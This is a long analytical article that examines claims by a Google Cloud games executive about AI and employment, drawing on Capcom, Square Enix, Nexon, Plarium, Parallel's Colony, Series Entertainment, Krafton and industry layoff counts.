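In October Capcom set out plans for the RE Engine, the in-house software it uses to build almost all its games. It wants an engine for developing games "together with AI", and it has published two of its tools, RE:Dox and RE:Log, so that AI models can learn how they work. The upgrade, called REX, will gradually add AI-assisted programming and testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Resident Evil Developer Capcom Details RE Engine REX Plan* (2026). Haddick reports that the planned agents would play builds of a game, look for visual faults and problems with memory or performance, and suggest a fix. A developer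 would then make the change by hand.

Those agents would take over some of the fault diagnosis that both programmers and testers now do. Any effect on the number of programmers Capcom employs would be easier to see than the loss of an outside testing contract, because the company's published annual headcount includes permanent programmers.

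## What Square Enix, Nexon and Plarium use AI for, and what happened to their staff

Buser named three other customers in Cologne, but there is much less evidence about their staff than about Capcom's. Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of Final Fantasy and Dragon Quest, is the most important of the three. Buser cited its use of AI in non-player characters, which probably replaces little human work. But Square Enix also wants to automate most of its testing. It published that target in November 2025, on the same day that news broke of job cuts at its American and British offices.

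### Chatty Slimey, the companion in Dragon Quest X

Square Enix and Google are building a companion called Oshaberi Slimey (Chatty Slimey) for Dragon Quest X, a 14-year-old online role-playing game. Buser told Gizmodo that new players often don't know how to start in a game that old. The companion teaches them how to play and encourages them.

The player types a message or sends a stamp, and Slimey answers aloud. It can comment on its surroundings, recommend a quest and remember what the player told it the day before. It also starts conversations itself, for instance when the player logs in, takes a photo or changes equipment. According to ASCII.jp's *「ドラクエXの世界観を壊さない」Gemini実装* (2026), which covers a talk by the developers, a reply goes through five steps:

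1. The request from the player's game passes through a security layer.
2. The system sends it to one of two AI agents, one for conversations the player starts and one for those Slimey starts.
3. A more specialised agent for that kind of request produces a raw answer.
4. Other software processes the language, judges the emotion and generates the voice.
5. The answer passes through the security layer again and reaches the player.

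The developers considered ordinary text-to-speech software. Sakuma, one of the programmers, said it was good enough as human speech but lacked something as a game character's voice. They chose a version of Gemini made for live conversation because it responds quickly and lets them adjust Slimey's intonation, energy and odd sentence ending, "desura", by changing the prompt.

Writers usually script a game companion's lines, and an actor records them. Slimey generates its lines during play, so it replaces a little of that work. But most of what Slimey does is new, because no studio could have paid people to hold a private conversation with every player at any hour. Square Enix also needed programmers to build it. Writers' and actors' jobs would be at greater risk if studios began using the same technique for characters whose lines people now write and record.

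Square Enix had run only a closed test of the companion, in April and May 2026, though Buser spoke to Gizmodo as if players already had it. ASCII.jp reported on 19 August that the company was still working towards a release in the second half of the game's current version. It was too early for the feature to have changed anyone's job in running the game.

### What automating 70% of testing would mean

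Square Enix's plans for testing have more to do with jobs. In its *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (2025), an investor presentation dated 6 November, the company set a goal to "automate 70% of QA and debugging tasks" by the end of 2027. It assigned the work to a team of more than ten people, made up of its own engineers and researchers from the Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory at the University of Tokyo. The company said it wanted to make QA more efficient and gain a competitive advantage.

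Square Enix did not mention cutting testers, but PC Gamer's *Square Enix aims to have AI doing 70% of its QA work* treats the goal as a "quiet statement" of intent to replace the QA workforce. Its main argument is that layoffs have tended to follow when Square Enix talks about efficiency. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the effect on staff could be quite different depending on what the company counts toward the 70% and how much testing it does.

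Square Enix's goal is a share of tasks, and tasks take different amounts of time. Suppose a game needs 1,000 tests, of which 700 take an hour each and 300 take two hours, for a total of 1,300 hours. If software does all the one-hour tests, Square Enix has automated 70% of the tasks but only 54% of the hours, and a team of 100 testers would still have work for 46 people rather than 30. If the software does 70% of the tests starting with the longest, it replaces more than 70% of the hours. Square Enix did not explain in the presentation how it counts a task or what share it had already automated, so outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it has reached the goal.

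The target also covers debugging, so some of the 70% could come from the hours programmers spend finding and fixing faults, not just from testers' work.

The amount of testing could go up or down. Buser hopes AI will let publishers make three or four games in place of one, but Square Enix's policy is nearly the opposite. It is moving "from quantity to quality", which means making fewer games and concentrating on its major series, so its testers are unlikely to spend the hours they save on extra titles.

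Square Enix might need much more testing because it is releasing games on more platforms. Final Fantasy VII Rebirth first came out only on PlayStation 5, but the company planned to launch Dragon Quest VII Reimagined on PlayStation 5, Switch 2, Xbox and PC. If each version needed a full round of testing, the work would quadruple, which is more than the 3.3-fold increase that would keep every tester busy if software did 70% of the hours. The real increase is surely smaller, because many faults are common to all versions and testers need to find them only once. Still, the extra versions are a better reason to doubt PC Gamer's reading than the company's silence about layoffs.

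### The job cuts of 6 November 2025

News of the layoffs broke within hours of the presentation. GamesRadar+'s *Mass layoffs hit Square Enix hours after it shares plans* cites an IGN report that up to 137 jobs were at risk in the UK, along with an unknown number in the United States. British law required the company to consult staff before making the cuts, so the final UK number could have been lower.

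Square Enix told GamesRadar+ that it was reorganising in North America and Europe "to strengthen our development structure" and to market its games through one global strategy. In the presentation, Square Enix divided the overseas changes into two parts:

- In publishing, which covers marketing and sales, it complained of "an overly layered and segmented" organisation. It planned to reduce 11 divisions to four and save more than ¥3 billion a year.
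- In development, it decided to close its overseas studios and concentrate the work in Japan. It expected to book ¥11.8 billion in restructuring costs that year after reviewing its overseas games and teams.

The plan behind these changes dates from May 2024. Gematsu's *Square Enix announces new medium-term business plan* (2024) lists the problems it was meant to solve, including a slowdown in phone and browser games and low profits on high-definition (HD) games, the company's term for its big console and PC titles. PC Gamer notes that the restructuring had already led to layoffs in the US and Europe that year, so Square Enix was cutting jobs there well before it published the testing target.

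Square Enix's finances support the first of those reasons, at least at the start of the plan. The figures below come from its *Progress Report on the Medium-Term Business Plan* (2026), published in May.

| Year to March | Group operating profit | Operating margin | Operating profit on HD games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ¥32.5 billion | 9.1% | −¥8.1 billion |
| 2025 | ¥40.5 billion | 12.5% | ¥3.3 billion |
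| 2026 | ¥54.7 billion | 18.4% | ¥14.1 billion |

Square Enix's HD games were losing money when it drew up the plan, but they were profitable again by the time of the November layoffs. On the day of the cuts, Square Enix (2025) reported that the group's operating income for the half-year had risen 28.8%, although sales had fallen 15%. Buser attributes the industry's job losses to a broken business. That may explain why the restructuring began in 2024, but it fits the later cuts less well. A company can also cut jobs to raise its margin, and Square Enix had promised investors a 15% margin by March 2027.

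### Did AI have anything to do with the layoffs?

People had understandable reasons to connect the two announcements. In its plan, Square Enix listed the use of AI in Japan and the overseas publishing reforms under the same heading, as ways to "create additional foundational stability", and justified both as gains in efficiency. The company's interest in AI also began at about the same time as the restructuring. According to GamesRadar+, chief executive Takashi Kiryu said in 2024 that he wanted the company to be "aggressive" with the technology.

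However, the details suggest separate causes. The testing project was in Japan, while the cuts were overseas. The target was two years away, and a research team of little more than ten people was still developing the technology, which could hardly have taken over the work of a hundred or more people in November 2025. The cuts also went far beyond testing, since closing a studio eliminates every job there. GamesRadar+ cites a report that they would affect "nearly all areas" of the business, and several people who announced they had lost their jobs were community managers, who talk to players on the company's behalf.

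Neither the presentation nor the company's statement gives AI as a reason for the layoffs, and the news reports contain no evidence that it was one. Square Enix said it wanted a smaller overseas organisation and more of its development at home, which is the most likely explanation.

AI might still have contributed in two ways. First, Square Enix might have cut jobs partly to pay for AI. It set aside ¥80–100 billion over the three years for strategic investments, including AI, data marketing and buying other companies, but it published no separate figure for AI and did not link the savings from layoffs to that budget. Second, managers who expect to automate a task may be less inclined to keep the people who do it. Only internal documents or testimony from the people involved could show whether either happened.

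Square Enix also said in the presentation that it would review "development support functions" and how it assigns staff to them, in Japan as well as abroad. It did not define the term, but testing is often one of these functions, so the review could matter more for testers than the overseas layoffs. If the company cuts testing jobs as its tools improve, the cuts are likely to come from this review, and the people affected would be in Japan.

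A cut there might be hard to see because Japanese courts make it difficult to dismiss permanent staff. A company with too many testers is more likely to move them to other work or shrink the team without layoffs.

### The testing tool since then

Takeshi Aramaki, who runs Square Enix's AI and engine development division, presented a working AI tool for game testing at Google Cloud Next Tokyo at the end of July 2026. According to Automaton West's *Square Enix debuts AI-powered QA testing platform* (2026), Gemini analyzes the picture on screen, works out what is happening in the game and operates the controller accordingly. Aramaki showed a video of it consulting a map and steering a character without help. He said developers needed an AI that could also process a game's sounds and detect small visual changes, which a chatbot could not do.

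The tool seems to leave more decisions to the AI model than Capcom's agents do, since those agents mostly follow rules that engineers wrote. That could save the work of writing rules for each game, but it might make the tool's mistakes harder to trace. A video of one successful run doesn't show how often the tool gets lost or misses a fault.

Aramaki said the company was automating QA because developers' workload had been growing. If so, the tool does at least some testing that the existing staff would have struggled to finish. Aramaki's explanation is a statement of intent, and it agrees with what Buser said in Cologne. But a company with a growing workload can hire people or buy software, and buying software can mean fewer new jobs even if nobody leaves.

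The Japanese government may be helping to pay for the Gemini tool. In June, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry chose Square Enix for subsidies under its IP360 programme. One of the projects is a platform for "fully automating the process" of testing, from designing the tests to playing the game, spotting graphical faults and checking text. Automaton West thinks this is very likely the Gemini tool because the descriptions match closely.

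If that is right, Square Enix's ambitions go beyond 70%. They also weaken Buser's assurance to Gizmodo that AI lets testers move on to "higher-order" work, such as judging whether a weapon is too powerful. Deciding what to test and how is also higher-order work, and it is the first thing on the project's list to automate. Testers would still judge matters of taste and balance, but some would lose work that might have been a step up from repetitive checks.

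Artists' work could be affected as well. *自社3Dアセットで学習した3D生成AIを研究開発する…スクウェア・エニックスの取り組みとは？* (気賀沢, 2026), a report from the CEDEC conference, describes the company's research into AI that generates 3D models after training on the company's own 3D assets. The software learns to do part of the artists' job from earlier work by artists. It was still research, so it couldn't have explained any job cuts up to then.

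In its May 2026 report to investors, Square Enix gave no figure for its progress toward the 70% testing target. The deadline is the end of 2027, so the omission doesn't mean that the company has given up or fallen behind. The report's only example of AI use was a manga production tool, suggested by an employee in a company contest, that streamlines the instructions for placing text on the page.

In Japan, according to the same report, Square Enix expanded its training for new employees, introduced a rotation programme and created a career path for senior specialists. This is encouraging for staff there, because a company that expected to do without beginners would have little reason to expand their training. But more training does not necessarily mean more hiring, and Square Enix did not say how many people it recruited or how many of them were testers.

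The one recent figure for Square Enix's total staff comes from DeepL (2026), which sells the company translation software and put it at more than 4,600 employees in March. A single rounded figure can't show whether the workforce has grown or shrunk since 2024, and it doesn't separate testers from artists or shop staff.

Square Enix's profits give it some freedom to keep staff. *Square Enix sees steady profit growth in its game business* (Đorđe P, 2026) reports that they were still growing in the half-year results of 11 November 2026. But profits were also growing when the company made the cuts of the previous November, so profit growth doesn't guarantee that it will keep staff.

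### Nexon and chat moderation

Buser cited Nexon, the publisher of the online game MapleStory, as an example of a company using AI to moderate chat. He told Gizmodo that filtering out abuse is the most widespread use of AI during gameplay, and that the model is often Gemini. Studios can also train the model to detect harmful images. He was speaking about the industry in general and did not describe Nexon's system.

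The older method is a list of banned words. It is cheap to run, but players get around it by changing a letter, and it can block a harmless message that contains a banned string. A language model can consider the surrounding conversation, so it is more likely to distinguish a threat from two friends joking about a battle. A typical system scores each message, blocks the worst ones immediately, lets most through and sends doubtful cases to a person. Staff also handle appeals from players who think an automated penalty was unfair.

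People did some of this work before, but they could never have done all of it. If a game's players send a million messages a day and a moderator needs five seconds to read each one, reading them all would take about 1,390 hours, or 174 people working eight-hour shifts. Publishers instead relied on word lists and had staff look mainly at messages that other players reported, so when AI reads every message, it is mostly doing reading that staff didn't do before.

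AI moderation's effect on jobs depends on how the publisher moderated before. As an invented example, suppose the AI passes 1% of the million messages to people, who spend 30 seconds on each. That is 83 hours of work a day, which takes about ten people. A publisher whose staff used to review 20,000 player reports a day at the same speed needed about 21 people, so it could now manage with half as many. A publisher that had used only a word list would have to hire ten. We can't tell from a publisher's use of AI moderation alone whether it employs more or fewer moderators than before.

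Buser promotes AI moderation as a way to keep players, not to save on wages. Abuse drives people away from a game, he said, so a studio can measure what it gains when fewer players leave. This supports his remark about intent, since it makes a company less likely to buy such a system to remove its moderators. The company could still find later that it needs fewer moderators.

Neither Mobilegamer.biz nor Gizmodo quotes Buser on how many moderators Nexon had before or after it adopted AI, so the example, as he presented it, does not show whether a team at Nexon got smaller. Nexon's total headcount would not show this either. The useful figures would be how many moderators work at Nexon and at outside firms, and how many cases each person handles.

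### Plarium and player data

Buser cited Plarium, which makes the mobile game Raid: Shadow Legends, as an example of a company crunching data. In his earlier interview with Mobilegamer.biz, he named Plarium and King, the maker of Candy Crush, as major customers for "unifying data silos".

A data silo is a store of information that people elsewhere in the company can't easily use. A mobile publisher might keep its advertising results in one system, purchases in another and records of play in a third. The marketing team can see which advert brought in the most players, but not whether those players were still playing a month later. Once engineers combine the records and match them by player, an analyst can follow someone from the advert to their first purchase to the day they quit.

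Companies often use combined data of this kind to train models that predict what players will do. The model learns from past players how behaviour in the first few days relates to later spending or quitting. It then scores each new player, and the marketing team can use the scores to decide who should get an offer or which adverts to buy again. Buser's remarks about Plarium concerned the data itself, so they don't show that the company uses Google's AI for such predictions.

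Joining up databases doesn't necessarily involve AI. A company could use Google Cloud's older databases and analytics tools to do everything described in his spring interview, so Plarium may be a weaker example of AI adoption than its place on the list suggests.

Most of the people whose work changes are analysts, data engineers and marketers, rather than the game's artists or programmers. An analyst who used to spend the morning copying figures between spreadsheets can get the answer in minutes. The company might then need fewer analysts, or managers might ask many more questions because answers come faster. Building and maintaining the combined system also creates new work for data engineers, at least for a while.

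Buser gave no staffing figures for Plarium in either account. The Swedish group MTG bought Plarium from Aristocrat in 2025, which would also make any figures from that period hard to interpret. New owners often merge departments such as finance and marketing, which can reduce the number of analysts for reasons unrelated to software.

### How much four customers can prove

Of the four companies, only Capcom has published figures relevant to Buser's claim about team size, and they cover all its developers rather than a particular team. Square Enix did reduce teams, but there is no sign that those teams had adopted AI. Buser told Gizmodo that he couldn't think of a team that had got smaller. That could therefore be true of the AI projects he knows, even though one of his main customers was closing studios.

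Even four good examples would not be much evidence. Suppose that one in ten studios that adopt AI later reduces the team that uses it. If four of these studios were picked at random, there would be a 66% chance that none had reduced that team (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). If the rate were one in four, the chance would still be 32%, or 75% if Capcom were the only example.

Buser is a salesman and naturally talks about customers who are pleased and willing to appear in public, so these companies are not a random sample. Google Cloud also quotes a technical director at Square Enix on a page promoting Atlas, a company that builds AI tools for game studios on Google's systems. He or she calls working with Atlas "a game changer". Square Enix also promotes its games together with Google, and in July the two companies held a Dragon Quest treasure hunt in Tokyo that used Gemini. A studio that had just replaced its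 testers would be a poor choice for such publicity, and a studio that had closed couldn't take part.

The choice of countries may bias the sample further. Buser's two most detailed examples, Capcom and Square Enix, are Japanese, and he told Gizmodo that customers in Japan and the rest of Asia are "almost, as a rule, very advanced with AI". It is difficult to dismiss permanent staff in Japan, so a team there may stay the same size for some time after software takes over part of its work, even if the same tool might lead to layoffs at an American studio.

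Carefully documented examples would still help test the claim about team size. They could show that a studio can automate thousands of hours of testing and keep its testers, and what the testers do instead. One well-documented case of a team that shrank because of AI would refute the general claim that AI doesn't shrink teams.

Even complete staff figures from these four companies could not establish the claim about employment, because they would leave out job losses at contractors and rival studios. They would also exclude any gains at small studios that Buser never mentioned, which might use AI to get started and hire their first employees.

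## Colony and Series Entertainment: games and studios built around AI

In Cologne, Buser also described two companies that rely on AI much more heavily than his four big customers do. Parallel Studios makes Colony, in which AI directs characters and creates objects while people play. Series Entertainment makes romance games for Netflix, and Buser said AI had cut its development time by about 90%. He presented neither as an established team that added AI and kept its staff. They matter more for the claim about employment, because studios like these might make games with far fewer people, or games that nobody would otherwise have paid for.

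### How Colony works

Colony is a free strategy game for phones, set on a ruined future Earth. According to BlockchainGamer.biz's *Parallel launches AI-powered Colony*, players start with a reactor, gather resources, upgrade buildings, recruit colonists and fight off attacks. They can also raid other players' colonies. This standard design is called 4X, short for explore, expand, exploit and exterminate.

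In his March sales text, Buser described the colonists as Gemini-powered agents with lasting memories, personalities and ambitions, which keep socialising and gathering resources while the player is offline. Parallel's *Colony Game Guide* explains how they worked in an early test version. The player filled in a "psychological evaluation" that set the colonist's starting personality. After that, the player acted as a small companion robot and could influence the colonist only by chatting with it. The software chose the colonist's goals and determined whether it followed the player's instructions. A basic item took about 15 minutes to make and a better one about two hours, so the colonist had work to do between the player's visits.

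Parallel has since begun presenting Colony more like an ordinary strategy game, though players still shape a colonist's personality and talk to it. They can also type their own answer to a crisis instead of picking one from a list, but BlockchainGamer.biz notes that this may require a subscription. Charging for it would make sense, because a studio pays for computing every time a model produces a new line, while it pays a writer only once for a scripted one.

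### From a typed sentence to a helmet

Colony's Fabricator lets players design their own weapons and helmets. Suppose someone wants a helmet shaped like a beetle:

1. The player types a description.
2. An image model draws a flat preview. Buser's March text names Google's Nano Banana as the model behind Colony's crafting.
3. The player looks at the preview and decides whether to go ahead.
4. Software turns the design into a 3D object.
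5. The player equips the helmet. Making it uses up Weave, a currency within the game.

The fourth step is the hardest. A picture shows the helmet from one side, but the game must draw it from every side, so the software has to generate the rest. Meta (2026) says its own 3D generator works in stages, with one for the shape and one for the texture (the colour and detail of the surface). The object must also fit the character and be simple enough for a phone to draw quickly.

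Parallel, like Square Enix, works with the AI toolmaker Atlas. Atlas (2026) lists similar steps in its system for making 3D objects: generation, texturing, optimisation and integration with the game engine. *The AI-powered shift to "living games"* (Buser, 2025), an article on Google's partners, includes footage of Colony "using Atlas technology", and SiliconANGLE (2026) names Parallel among the studios on Atlas's platform. None of these accounts makes clear whether Atlas's software builds the players' helmets or only helped Parallel's own artists.

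Parallel has kept the Fabricator's job fairly narrow, which probably helps it work. Helmets and most weapons are rigid, so the software doesn't have to model bending. They are also purely decorative, so a strange design can't give anyone an unfair advantage. For tools that do affect play, people consult a separate AI character called Skipjack, and the results go through a conventional crafting system that requires resources and waiting time.

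The Fabricator does some work that artists do in other games, but most of its work is work no artist would have been hired to do. Tejas Kulkarni, whose company sells AI for making 3D models, said in SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud is helping gaming startups use AI to change the industry* (2025) that a single object such as a chair could take 16 hours to make, though he may have picked a slow example. At that rate, 10,000 different helmets would take 160,000 hours, or 1,000 people working for a month. A conventional studio would never pay for that, but it might make 50 helmets and offer the same ones to everyone. Those would take five people a month, so in this example the Fabricator displaces at most five person-months of artists' work.

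### Parallel's move from blockchain to AI

Parallel became known for a science-fiction card game that uses blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. In March 2024 it announced that it had raised $35 million, according to *Parallel Studios raises US$35 million in financing from investors including Coinbase Ventures* (2024), published by its law firm, Fasken. Its backers include Coinbase Ventures, the investment arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, and the Solana Foundation, which supports the Solana blockchain.

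Parallel moved from blockchain to AI gradually. Its original plan for Colony combined the two, with AI characters that would own cryptocurrency wallets and transact on their own. The first public test, in September 2025, was open only to owners of Seeker, a phone from Solana's mobile company. Parallel also promised to spend most of Colony's revenue from the first three months on buying back and destroying PRIME, its own cryptocurrency token, according to SolanaFloor's *Parallel Studios Debuts Colony Exclusively on Solana Seeker*. That money would support the token's price rather than pay wages. By the worldwide release, blockchain was much less prominent in the game's app store descriptions.

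Colony came out on iPhone and Android on 3 September 2026, ten days after Buser's talk. Mobilegamer.biz's *New game digest* (2026) called this a "silent launch", with a marketing push still to come. When Buser praised the game and Google showed it on its stand, only people with a Seeker phone had been able to play it at home. Google had a commercial reason to promote Colony, because the game runs on Google's models and servers.

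Colony's reception is hard to judge because the launch reports contain no player ratings, download numbers or revenue. They also don't give the number of people who made the game. At this stage, a headcount would show how many people Parallel chose to employ, but not how many jobs the game's own sales can support, because investors' money has probably covered much of the payroll.

### What the 90% figure measures

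Series Entertainment has released games. Buser said in Cologne that AI had let the team "cut their entire development pipeline down by about 90%", measured in time, Mobilegamer.biz reported. In April, however, he had applied the 90% figure to "iteration and development time", according to GamesIndustry.biz's interview *This is not a sustainable business model*. He told Gizmodo that iteration time runs from having an idea to testing it in a live environment.

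A studio could cut its iteration time by 90% without finishing its games anything like 90% sooner. Writers might be able to try out a new scene in one day instead of ten, but the publisher could still take just as long to approve the script. If AI cuts the time for a share *c* of the schedule by 90%, and the stages follow one another, the whole schedule shrinks by

0.9 × *c*

When *c* is one half, the game takes 45% less time to make. AI would have to make every stage ten times as fast to cut the total time by 90%.

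The figure comes from Buser, whose employer supplies Series with its AI infrastructure, and he did not say who measured the reduction, on which game or against what baseline. The baseline is especially unclear because he calls Series an "AI-native" studio. If it has used AI from the beginning, it had no older pipeline of its own to compare against, so the comparison must be with another studio or an estimate. Josh English, the company's chief technology officer, told SiliconANGLE in 2025 that AI "radically reduces" the cost and time of producing new content, but he gave no percentage.

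The type of game also affects how much AI can save. Buser's examples were The Ultimatum: Choices and Single's Inferno: Choices, interactive romances that share their names with Netflix reality shows. These games are mostly text and pictures, which generative AI produces easily, and they don't need the combat system or large 3D world of a Monster Hunter game. A 90% saving is more plausible for them than for Capcom's games, and Capcom could infer little from it about its own schedule.

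The labour saved also depends on team size. If Series kept its team the same size and finished in a tenth of the time, each game would need 90% less labour. With twice as many people it would need 80% less, and with half as many, 95% less. Buser described a "relatively small games team" at Series but gave no number. Neither he nor English mentioned layoffs there, though they would have had little reason to.

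Other studios that describe themselves as AI-first report similar gains, but not for every kind of work. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Seriously though*, an executive at the French publisher TapNation estimated that AI had made asset creation about 90% faster but coding only 30–40% faster. Cosmic Lounge, a puzzle-game studio, claimed a 20-fold rise in productivity. But the article found that studios were not yet conceiving, building and releasing new games in a fraction of the usual time. TapNation was still mostly using GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so coding gains may be much larger today.

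### Whether players want these games

AI-first studios can create lasting jobs only if enough people play their games. Plunkett, writing for the games site Aftermath the day after Buser's talk, saw little sign that enough people will.

 

His article answers a Google blog post in which Buser gave three examples of AI improving what players experience. Colony was not among them. Besides Chatty Slimey, Buser chose these two:

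- YOU vs. Zombies, by 10Six Games, lets players describe a hero, such as a "fire-breathing ballerina", and uses Gemini to create it in the studio's own art style.
- Teammates, a Ubisoft prototype, lets players give spoken orders to AI squadmates.

Plunkett called the three examples "minor, annoying and deeply unpopular gimmicks". He argued that after three or four years of heavy promotion, AI should have produced something people love, such as a role-playing game with witty characters or a life simulation with an interesting friend.

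Plunkett's evidence that the examples are unpopular is uneven. For Chatty Slimey, he links to an English-language article about fans' concerns and a Reddit thread, but Square Enix is building the companion for a game in Japan and had run only a closed test. He had never heard of YOU vs. Zombies and judged it after looking it up. Still, Google picked these examples to impress people, so it is fair to ask why they aren't better. Plunkett also says that AI will never be funny or create anything, a much stronger claim than three weak examples can support.

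Buser did not mention Plunkett in the interview that Gizmodo published a week after the talk, but earlier in the year he told Mobilegamer.biz that hostility towards AI in general reminded him of the resistance he once met at GDC to 3D graphics and online play. "There will always be holdouts," he said in remarks quoted by TechSpot, adding that "we're seeing a major shift". His comments imply that players will come round once they see the benefits.

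They may, but Buser's comparison uses only technologies that succeeded and leaves out failures such as Stadia. He admitted to Gizmodo that in his 30 years in the industry, predictions often haven't come true. The resistance he remembers was at GDC, a conference for developers, so it is weak evidence about players.

Buser also told Gizmodo that Western players increasingly distinguish between AI that does background work and AI that makes the art and music they see and hear. That could be a problem for Colony, where generated objects are a main attraction. But players who ask for a beetle helmet may not mind that AI made it, even if they would object to finding AI art in a game they had bought.

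### Jobs at a studio with nobody to dismiss

A new studio that starts with ten people and AI has no larger team to cut, so Buser's claims about intent and team size will usually be true of it, no matter how much human work the software does. Any lost jobs are ones that another employer would have offered.

Suppose ten people make a game that would once have taken 40 people the same length of time. If nobody would have made it without AI, the industry gains ten jobs. If a publisher would otherwise have hired a conventional studio, the industry loses 30. Let *q* be the probability that the game would have been made anyway. The expected change in jobs is

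10 − 40 × *q*

which is negative when *q* is above 25%. If AI reduced the labour by 90%, so that only four people were needed, the threshold would fall to 10%. The more labour AI saves, the surer we have to be that a game is truly additional before counting its jobs as a gain.

For Series, *q* could be fairly high. Netflix might have paid another studio to make a romance game, though it might have ordered fewer at a higher price. For Colony's Fabricator, *q* is close to zero, because no studio could employ artists to make a separate helmet for every player. But much of the rest of the game is base-building of the kind other studios already make with conventional teams.

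At Light Hour Games, another AI-first studio, it is hard to tell whether AI eliminated jobs or let the same number of people try more ideas. One of its founders told Mobilegamer.biz that five people made 13 versions of a game in their first year. A conventional studio might have needed more staff to do that, or it might have kept the same five people and tried only three or four ideas.

AI-first studios still say they need people. Piero Molino of Studio Atelico says in Mobidictum's *What it truly means to be an “AI-First” game studio* that making games requires "humans at every stage of the process". But one person at each stage would meet that requirement.

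Better data could help distinguish displaced jobs from additional ones:

| Data | Would suggest displaced jobs | Would suggest additional jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher's alternative | A similar game from a larger studio | No game at all |
| Games ordered and labour per game, including contractors | Less labour per game and about as many games | Enough extra games to offset the saving |
| Headcount after a successful release | Stays flat as revenue grows | Rises with revenue |
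| Sales and staffing at rival studios | Fall as the new game gains players | Hold steady |

Series would be easier to study than Parallel because it has made several games for the same customer, Netflix. Netflix should know what it paid other studios for comparable games and how long they took. A researcher who had that information and the number of people who worked on each game could check the 90% figure and estimate how much labour the saving represents.

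## Job cuts in which AI was named or blamed

Buser's examples, which include Capcom and Colony, came from companies that were pleased with AI. The cases most likely to refute him are at companies that cut jobs. By the fullest count, game companies laid off about 55,000 people between the start of 2022 and early November 2026, but specific claims that AI was responsible are much rarer.

### How many people lost their jobs

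The fullest count of games layoffs comes from Amir Satvat, a business development director at Tencent Games who also runs ASGC, a community that helps people find work in games. He combines public reports with information from about 5,000 companies whose vacancies he lists, according to GamesBeat's *Gaming layoffs slowed from 15,631 in 2024 to 9,053 in 2025* (2026). The Game Industry Layoff Tracker uses only announced numbers.

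| Year | Satvat | Game Industry Layoff Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,500 (the tracker's figure) | 8,500 |
| 2023 | 10,500 (the tracker's figure) | 10,500 |
| 2024 | 15,631 | 14,600 |
| 2025 | 9,197 (revised from 9,053) | 5,300 |
| 2026 | 10,977 by early November | – |

For 2025, Satvat's total is almost three-quarters higher than the tracker's. He says that about a third of that year's 150 or so layoffs appear in public lists with a question mark, a range or no number, and that others never reach the news. He also found that the tracker's own entries for 2025 add up to 5,931. His private information probably makes his count more complete, but outsiders can't easily check it.

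His forecasts have been much less reliable than his counts. In early January he expected about 8,000 layoffs in 2026. By late July he expected 14,259 and had confirmed 9,781, according to GamesBeat's *Game industry layoffs projected to hit 14,259 in 2026* (2026). *2026年全球游戏行业裁员岗位达10977个 已超过2025年全年* (2026), from the Chinese games site 3DM, is the source of the November count in the table and gives a lower forecast of about 13,000 for the year.

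Even the confirmed figure may include people who had not yet lost their jobs. According to GamesBeat, the two largest layoffs made up about 44% of the July total, or roughly 4,200 people. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, had cut about 1,000 jobs. Microsoft had cut 1,600 in games and announced another 1,600 over the following year. Together, these cuts add up to about 4,200, so Satvat probably counted Microsoft's second round before it happened.

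A third count, by TradingPlatforms, is far lower. It had verified about 3,700 job losses by mid-June, according to IANS's *Gaming industry layoffs top 3,700 globally in 2026 so far* (2026), while Satvat had already confirmed 4,674 by early April.

All three counts include people who later found other jobs. Satvat also estimates that the world's games workforce grew slightly over four years while North America's shrank by 11.5%, according to GamesBeat's *Global gaming’s workforce grew 0.6% in 4 years* (2026). The global workforce can therefore remain stable despite tens of thousands of layoffs. The three counts also leave out vacancies that studios never filled and don't separate losses by cause, so they can't show how many jobs AI eliminated.

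### Why companies were already cutting

Most explanations of the layoffs start with the pandemic. People stuck at home in 2020 spent far more on games, and companies hired and bought studios as if that growth would continue. When it stopped, they had more staff than their sales could support.

Higher interest rates then made long projects harder to fund. If a game will earn an investor $100 million in five years, that money is worth about $95 million today at an interest rate of 1%, but only about $75 million at 6%. A game that looked worth funding in 2021 could look like a bad investment two years later, even if its sales forecast hadn't dropped.

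Mergers caused further cuts. The Swedish group Embracer had bought dozens of studios when a $2 billion deal fell through in 2023. It closed or sold 44 studios and roughly halved its headcount, though some of the departing staff kept their jobs under new owners. Microsoft paid $68.7 billion for Activision Blizzard and cut 1,900 game jobs in January 2024. It also cancelled a survival game that Blizzard had worked on for more than six years. Rising costs, which Buser also blames, have made each cancellation or failure more damaging. Sony closed two studios in October 2024, cutting 210 jobs, after its online shooter Concord flopped.

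These causes explain most of the early layoffs better than AI does. About 35,000 of the 55,000 layoffs happened by the end of 2024, when generative AI could do only a small part of a developer's job, although some illustrators may already have been losing work to it. This timing argument is weaker for 2025 and 2026 because the tools have improved so much.

The industry also faced new problems in 2026. 3DM's *2026游戏业裁员超万人 29家工作室关门 日均44人失业* (2026), which relays an Insider Gaming report, blames a memory-chip shortage that has made consoles and PCs more expensive. It also says that publishers were afraid to release games close to Grand Theft Auto VI. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, attributes the component shortage partly to demand from AI data centres. If he is right, AI may be causing job losses in game development by raising hardware prices, without doing any of the developers' work.

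### Krafton: a hiring freeze in the name of AI

Krafton, the South Korean publisher of PUBG: Battlegrounds, comes closest to citing AI as a reason to employ fewer people. In autumn 2025 it declared itself an "AI-first" company. On 4 November its finance chief, Bae Dong-geun, told investors that Krafton had "frozen hiring company-wide", except for AI staff and teams developing original games. Eight days later Krafton offered its employees in South Korea money to leave, according to PC Gamer's *Krafton launches voluntary resignation program weeks after declaring its 'AI-first company' future*.

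The payments ranged from six months' salary for people in their first year to 36 months' for those with more than 11 years at the company. Employees of any rank or length of service could apply, according to Inven Global's *KRAFTON Launches Voluntary Separation Program Amid Major AI Transformation*. Krafton also planned to invest ₩100 billion in AI, including a cluster of the specialised chips that AI models run on.

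Bae denied that the aim was to save money. In the fuller version of his remarks in Briefly's *PUBG Publisher Krafton Offers Voluntary Resignations Following "AI-First" Investment*, he said that each person's productivity had to rise across the company, "so we are stopping hiring for now". The AI strategy was his reason for not hiring, whether he meant that AI already let existing staff do more or that a freeze would push them to learn how.

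Krafton said the resignation scheme was not a layoff. In a statement quoted by Insider Gaming, the company described it as support for people "proactively designing their growth direction", inside Krafton or elsewhere, during the "era of AI transformation".

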